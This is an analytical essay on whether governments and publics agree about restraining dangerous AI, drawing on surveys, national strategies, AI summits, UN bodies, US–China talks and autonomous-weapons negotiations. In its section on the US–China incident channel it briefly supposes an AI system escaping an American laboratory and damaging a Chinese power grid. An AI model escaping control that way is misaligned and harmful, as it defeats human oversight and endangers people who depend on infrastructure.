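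The study is better evidence that such readings exist than that they are typical of any country. The researchers identified 62 suitable people and interviewed 14, none from China or India. They asked for definitions "based on your cultural context", which encourages people to stress cultural differences. They also attribute the remark about Māori culture to a participant their table lists under Bangladesh, although two other participants came from New Zealand. Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that their experts do not represent whole cultures.

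Safety was not among the five values, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether governments agree on what makes an AI system dangerous. But the experts objected to outsiders deciding what the principles mean, and that complaint would apply to safety rules too. The Zambian participant described the usual attitude as "If it aligns with Western values, then it's good". Melville Herskovits made much the same complaint about human rights in 1947.

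### What national strategies leave out

Governments reveal more about their priorities when they make plans. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for AI strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had published one. They analysed 74 national strategies, including some updated versions, and three regional ones, and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each.

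| What the strategy contains | National strategies (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI as a principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity as a goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader as a goal | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

At least 45 governments endorsed ethical AI in their strategies without making human rights a goal. Fewer than 30 strategies encouraged public consultation, fewer than 30 focused on laws and regulation, and fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without policies to support it.

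These counts may exaggerate the problem. A government can protect human rights in its constitution and see no need to repeat them in an AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin make a similar point about national security, which governments often cover in a separate strategy. But their method gives a passing mention the same score as a detailed plan, so it could make a government look more committed than it is. They left out 11 strategies because these were not in English.

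The goal of becoming an AI leader is a bigger obstacle to joint restraint than vague ethical principles. It appears in 59 strategies, but each government means its own country should lead, so they cannot all get what they want. Even regional ambitions create competition, as Kenya's hope of becoming Africa's leading AI hub does with its neighbours.

Similar wording can also come from copying. African countries' national strategies follow the African Union's more closely than EU countries' strategies follow the European Commission's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with few AI specialists may rely on the African Union's text. In Europe, national strategies match the Commission's on economic aims and regulation, but many cover diversity and inclusion in less depth. The Nordic and Baltic countries share their regional strategy's broad commitments to ethics and democracy, but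 have many goals and methods that it does not include.

### What the public wants

Citizens may agree more than their governments' strategies suggest. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from the first half of 2025. A median of 34 per cent felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a median of 16 per cent felt more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 31 per cent of Kenyans, 24 per cent of Nigerians and 19 per cent of Indians. The survey did not cover China.

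By June 2026, worry about AI had become a political issue in many places. GZERO Media (2026) reported that month on a poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa and the United States. Just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and geopolitical rivalry.

The best comparison of what people want done about AI includes China. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They first asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Then they showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether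 governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | Support for regulation, 1–7 (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Safety or innovation? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not surveyed | 5.59 | Leaned towards safety | National |
| United States | 50% | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | No clear preference |
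| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | International |
| Germany | 29% | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | International |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 | Safety, less strongly | International |
| South Africa | 30% | 5.07 | Safety, less strongly | International |
| India | 19% | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | International |

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Many pairs contained two proposals with the same aim, so this gap implies that people chose safety about 60 per cent of the time when the aims differed. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, which implies that people chose the international proposal about 53 per cent of the time when the pair had one of each. This preference was stronger for AI in war than for AI at work or in policing.

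The Chinese preference for safety was small, and it was statistically significant only when the researchers did not weight the answers. Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, which lead in AI, and a limit would achieve little without them.

### How the question changes the answer

People can approve of international rules on AI and still prefer national ones, so this finding is compatible with a survey that seems to contradict it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, found that 70 per cent of people across 47 countries thought AI needed regulation, and that a clear majority in every country supported international law on AI. Respondents could endorse several kinds of regulation at once, and majorities in almost all countries endorsed every kind offered, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg made their respondents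 choose.

Results from India show how much a survey's wording and sample can matter. Indians were among the least concerned people in the Pew survey, but among the most nervous in a 30-country survey by the polling company Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nervousness rose most sharply in India. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so people could say yes to both. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 53 per cent were nervous and 52 per cent excited on average across the countries surveyed.

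In Pew's face-to-face interviews in India, fewer than half of respondents had heard even a little about AI. About a quarter didn't answer the question about concern, which helps to explain the low figure for concern. Yet 89 per cent trusted India to regulate AI effectively. Poushter and colleagues found that people's trust in a regulator closely followed their general opinion of it, so many Indians were probably expressing confidence in their country rather than a view of its AI policy.

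The options a poll offers matter within a single country too. Most American voters in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll agreed with a conditional ban on superintelligence. In June, AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 voters about several approaches to advanced AI, and most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. The two results are compatible, because a temporary ban with conditions is different from a permanent one. But a campaigner could quote either poll alone to give a different impression of what voters want.

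Online surveys also miss many poor people. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed so few Indians and South Africans with little schooling that they gave some of them more than 16 times the weight of an average participant. About 39 per cent of participants failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so carelessness does not seem to have produced the results.

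People in China may not feel free to answer frankly, even online, and choosing between international and national rules raises the sensitive subject of sovereignty. Chinese answers about regulation also varied unusually little, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.59 in the United States and 1.97 in India. This could reflect real agreement, a habit of avoiding extreme answers, or caution about departing from the government's position. The survey data aren't enough to determine which, so the Chinese preference for national rules is less certain than it appears.

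### Facts or values?

People who want different policies may disagree about what would happen or about how much it matters. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each expect a new AI system to bring 1 unit of benefit. Ana thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do 20 units of harm, so she calculates an expected harm of 0.4 units and wants to go ahead. Ben agrees about how bad the catastrophe would be but puts the chance at 10 per cent, so he calculates an expected harm of 2 units and wants to stop. Chloe accepts Ana's 2 per cent, but she counts future generations and puts the harm at 100 units, so her expected harm is also 2 units.

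Evidence that the chance is really 2 per cent would change Ben's mind but not Chloe's. Survey researchers who asked only whether to stop could not tell their views apart.

Lundgren and Tallberg provide the best evidence on which kind of disagreement is more common. People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly were more likely to choose safety over innovation. Being on the political left or right made no difference. This suggests that Ben's kind of disagreement explains more of the variation in how cautious people are. If so, better evidence about the danger could bring many people closer to agreement.

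But the evidence has limits. The researchers measured political views with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and did not ask how much people cared about future generations. They measured views of risk by asking whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society. Ben and Chloe could both call it a risk, although only Ben thinks catastrophe is more likely than Ana does. People's values may also influence which dangers they believe are real.

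Values seem to matter more for international limits. People who wanted their country to help solve global problems, even if it lost some sovereignty, were more likely to prefer international rules, and their view of AI's risks had less effect. So two people could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether their country should accept limits written with other countries.

The differences between countries are harder to explain. Concern about AI doesn't reliably predict them, since Brazilians were much more concerned than Germans in the Pew survey but preferred safety less strongly in the other survey. China had the highest support for regulation, although Gillespie and colleagues list it among the countries with the most trust in AI. Expected benefits probably account for some of the differences. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed tied to people's economic outlook, and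 Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies reported more benefits from AI. These differences partly reflect different beliefs about the facts, but a poor country may also have good reason to give economic growth more weight.

National interest is another likely explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries lead in AI. If so, a Chinese and a German citizen could share the same values and beliefs about the danger, yet want different rules because their countries stand to lose different things.

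None of these surveys compared how likely people in different countries thought an AI catastrophe was. Two-thirds of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute thought advanced AI was likely to significantly harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Without answers to the same question from China or India, we can't tell how much of the difference between these countries comes from different estimates of the risk.

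Even if people came to agree that AI was dangerous, they might not want to restrain it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries including China, Germany and the United States, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to its hypothesis. One possible reason is that people who fear AI also fear facing an enemy that has it. The Public First poll suggests that many people already think about AI as a race. In 11 of its 15 countries, a clear majority believed that China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. An American who believes that AI is dangerous and China is ahead could reasonably want a treaty, but could also want the Pentagon to catch up.

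## What has moved governments to agree on dangerous AI?

A government that fears AI can seek limits on it or try to get ahead of its rivals, and since 2023 the most powerful governments have done some of both. They have signed declarations, set up UN bodies and opened a channel for warning one another of accidents. They have justified these steps by citing shared human values, a common danger or national advantage.

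### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They warned that the most advanced AI systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose, and that countries could best address these risks together. They also wanted AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". So they gave the danger as their reason for cooperating and used values to describe the AI they hoped for. They promised to study the risks and keep meeting, but did not agree to restrict AI development. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release.

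The most definite promise at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, each promised to decide for itself what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds, but China did not sign their statement.

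France shifted the focus away from catastrophe at the Paris summit in February 2025, where about sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and good for the planet. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

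The United States, Britain and China were among the nearly ninety countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration following the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Indian hosts took their theme from a Sanskrit phrase meaning welfare and happiness for all, and the declaration covered training, economic growth and wider access to AI. It was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

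Support for these declarations therefore grew as their subject moved from danger to benefits. The New Delhi text comes closest to a humanist ethic, since its theme is the welfare of everyone, but a government could sign it without slowing any project. Bletchley's signatories did not accept any limits either, but they agreed in public that there was something to fear. Rivals in an assurance game need to know that the others share their fear.

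### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of forty experts, who serve as individuals and publish a yearly report on what AI can do and what risks it brings. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

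Governments accepted strict limits on both bodies. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body may deal with military AI. The Dialogue can produce summaries and common understandings but cannot make rules. A government that wanted to keep racing could therefore agree to both bodies while giving up almost nothing.

Even so, the agreement did not last. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries approved them, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and two abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The forty members include two Americans and two Chinese, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had supported the call for red lines in 2025.

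The American objection was about who should have authority over AI, not whether AI was dangerous. A report by scientists from rival countries could still narrow disagreements about how likely a catastrophe is, but only if governments trust the scientists. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, has rejected the panel.

### The United States and China

The United States has agreed to more with China than it has been willing to accept from the UN. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which is the clearest limit on AI that the two have accepted. The laureates in Rome later asked for a treaty on a similar point.

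The commitment included no means of verification, and it is hard to see what would work, since an inspector would have to examine the software in a rival's nuclear command. But neither country gave up much. A computer error could start a war that destroyed both of them, and no leader is likely to want a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Automation has some military appeal, because it could guarantee retaliation after an attack that killed the leadership. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose in the 1980s. When other countries brought a resolution on AI in nuclear command to the General Assembly in late 2025, the United States and Russia voted against it.

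Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in May 2026, when they met in Beijing and announced new channels for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of these channels as uncertain. By September, fear of catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that at the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Yet Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, found that officials from the two countries were already discussing the guardrails that Trump rejected in public.

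The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for all AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the two countries planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

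An incident channel can help governments that do not trust each other. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and damaged a Chinese power grid, China might take this for an attack and retaliate. The United States could prevent that with a prompt warning, without giving up any of its lead in AI. But the channel would not stop anyone from building such a system.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the official reasons for the dialogue on 10 November. It aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about the countries' differences and did not claim that they had the same values.

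Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that this had nothing to do with competition. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement, reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

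| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| A human involved in any major military operation (November 2026) | Yes, according to Bessent | Not in the official account |
| A limit on building more capable AI | No | No |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that a general approves a whole campaign and leaves the rest to machines. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would presumably count as a major operation.

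Both governments kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Trump used the same visit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two countries have so far agreed on measures that reduce the danger of an accidental war without affecting which of them leads in AI.

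### Autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons relies more on moral argument than any of these talks do. Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, has called for a treaty against such weapons since 2013.

Its central argument is about human dignity, which is also the basis of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, put the case to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He thought that a human should deliberate before anyone is killed. A machine cannot decide to show mercy or understand what it means to die. It matches a person to a pattern of data and fires. On this view, killing by machine wrongs the victim even if he is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully shoot under the laws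 of war.

Critics answer that older weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew shelling a wood does not consider each soldier in it, and no one considers the person who steps on a landmine. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunners at least decide when and where to fire, and many of these defenders want to ban landmines too. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin raised a harder objection, that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor anger.

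Suppose soldiers who choose their own targets would kill ten civilians by mistake in a hundred attacks, and autonomous weapons would kill six. Anyone who rejects the machines on grounds of dignity alone must accept four more deaths. But commanders may attack more often with weapons that are cheap and put no soldiers at risk. If they launched two hundred attacks instead of a hundred, the machines would kill twelve. The dignity argument matters most if the machines would save lives overall, because otherwise concern for civilians leads to the same conclusion.

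Most governments did not have to settle this, because they had other reasons to worry. They feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's crimes, that terrorists would get hold of the weapons and that machines could escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The General Assembly supported work on the subject by large majorities:

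| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

These resolutions asked for reports, consultations and progress towards negotiations, so a vote in favour did not commit a country to a ban. The United States voted for the first two, although it preferred voluntary standards to a treaty. Its vote changed after Trump returned to office, though the moral argument was the same.

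The treaty itself was up to the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus and met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. More than a hundred countries wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

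Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that it still refused to accept the word "negotiate" after a session that lasted through the final night. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that they have until 2028 to do so and names Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States and Russia.

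The moral appeal therefore persuaded most governments but not those whose agreement mattered most. This resembles the nuclear ban treaty more than the landmine ban, since many military officers thought landmines were of little use. Autonomous weapons seem to be growing more useful, partly because an enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. Countries at the Geneva talks cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

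The outcome also depended on the voting rule. The Geneva talks required consensus, so one government could block 127 others. The talks' failure therefore does not show that most countries were unmoved. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in Ottawa. They would probably get it sooner, but without Russia or the United States.

Even governments that favour a ban may disagree about what it covers. China said in 2018 that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons. It later explained that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has several features at once, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it can teach itself to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing under a ban that used this definition. The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants a broader ban, on any autonomous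 weapon that targets people.

### The White House Accord

Trump was more willing to accept restraint at home. On 29 September 2026, days after resisting curbs at his summit with Xi, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by American technology companies. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

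Companies may join for several reasons. Some of their leaders say they fear what they are building. An accident at one company could also turn the public against all of them, and most American voters already want firm human control of AI. A company that makes voluntary promises may hope to avoid a stricter law, and none would want to be the only one to refuse the president. For example, if an audit costs a company 2 and refusing would cost it 3 in lost contracts and goodwill, it will join even if it cares nothing about safety. If refusing would cost only 1.5, it will join only if it values the extra safety at more than 0.5.

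The Accord is evidence that competitors will accept some of the same precautions when a government asks them to and each can see the others joining. It does not show which motive led them to join. It is also too early to know how strict the auditors will be, or whether any company will delay a profitable system because of the auditors' findings.

It is even weaker evidence about agreement between states. The American government buys from these companies and can regulate them if they break their word, but nobody has that power over the United States and China. An auditor OpenAI has hired may see its secrets under a contract that American courts will enforce, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to admit a Chinese government inspector on the same terms. None of the six companies was Chinese. A government that wants to win an AI race also has its own reasons to want its companies' systems to be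 reliable.

Domestic audits could still make a treaty easier to reach. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot credibly promise a rival that they will stop. If American auditors learn to measure dangerous abilities and detect unreported training runs, negotiators could borrow their methods, but China would still need a way to check the results.

### How much stated reasons reveal

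Governments give reasons that suit their audience. A minister may speak of human dignity because she believes in it, because her voters do, or because it embarrasses a rival. Her words are stronger evidence of her belief when she has something to lose by saying them.

Almost everything governments have accepted on AI so far requires little of them, so it is weak evidence that they are sincerely worried. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be sincerely worried about AI or merely looking for an advantage. A worried government would sign a voluntary declaration 90 per cent of the time and an opportunistic one 80 per cent, since signing requires almost nothing. If the government signs, the chance that it is sincere rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If it instead admits foreign inspectors to its laboratories, which a worried government would do 60 per cent of the time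 and an opportunistic one 10 per cent, the chance rises to 86 per cent.

Refusing to sign can be just as hard to interpret. Britain, which had organised the Bletchley summit, said it rejected the Paris text partly because the text was too weak on security. Some critics suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which its government denied.

Self-interest explains the American and Chinese positions on global AI rules well. The United States leads in advanced chips and opposes such rules, while China is behind in chips and calls for coordination, which might slow the United States. But Chinese officials may also be sincerely worried, and a country that is behind has less to lose by acting on its worries than one that is ahead. Bessent's position is harder to explain by national advantage alone, because he argued for talks on shared risks while defending the American lead.

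Public statements can also hide concern. Trump publicly rejected guardrails while his officials discussed them with China. A leader who has promised voters that he will win may find it easier to say an agreement would avoid misunderstandings than to admit that he is afraid. Counting the reasons given in official speeches could therefore understate the role of fear, as well as overstate the role of compassion.

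With those cautions, common danger is the best-supported explanation for why the United States and China agreed to act, because both mentioned it and the steps they took would reduce it. Even Xi, who often speaks of the common values of humanity, justified cooperation in Shenzhen by pointing to safety risks. Appeals to common values brought more countries into declarations and General Assembly majorities, but concern for their own advantage seems to have limited what the leading powers would accept.

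Whatever his motives, Bessent has said on television that no major military operation should start without a human being, so journalists can ask the Pentagon what that means for its drones. Nobody can yet use Beijing's own words to ask it the same question. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could put the commitment in writing there.
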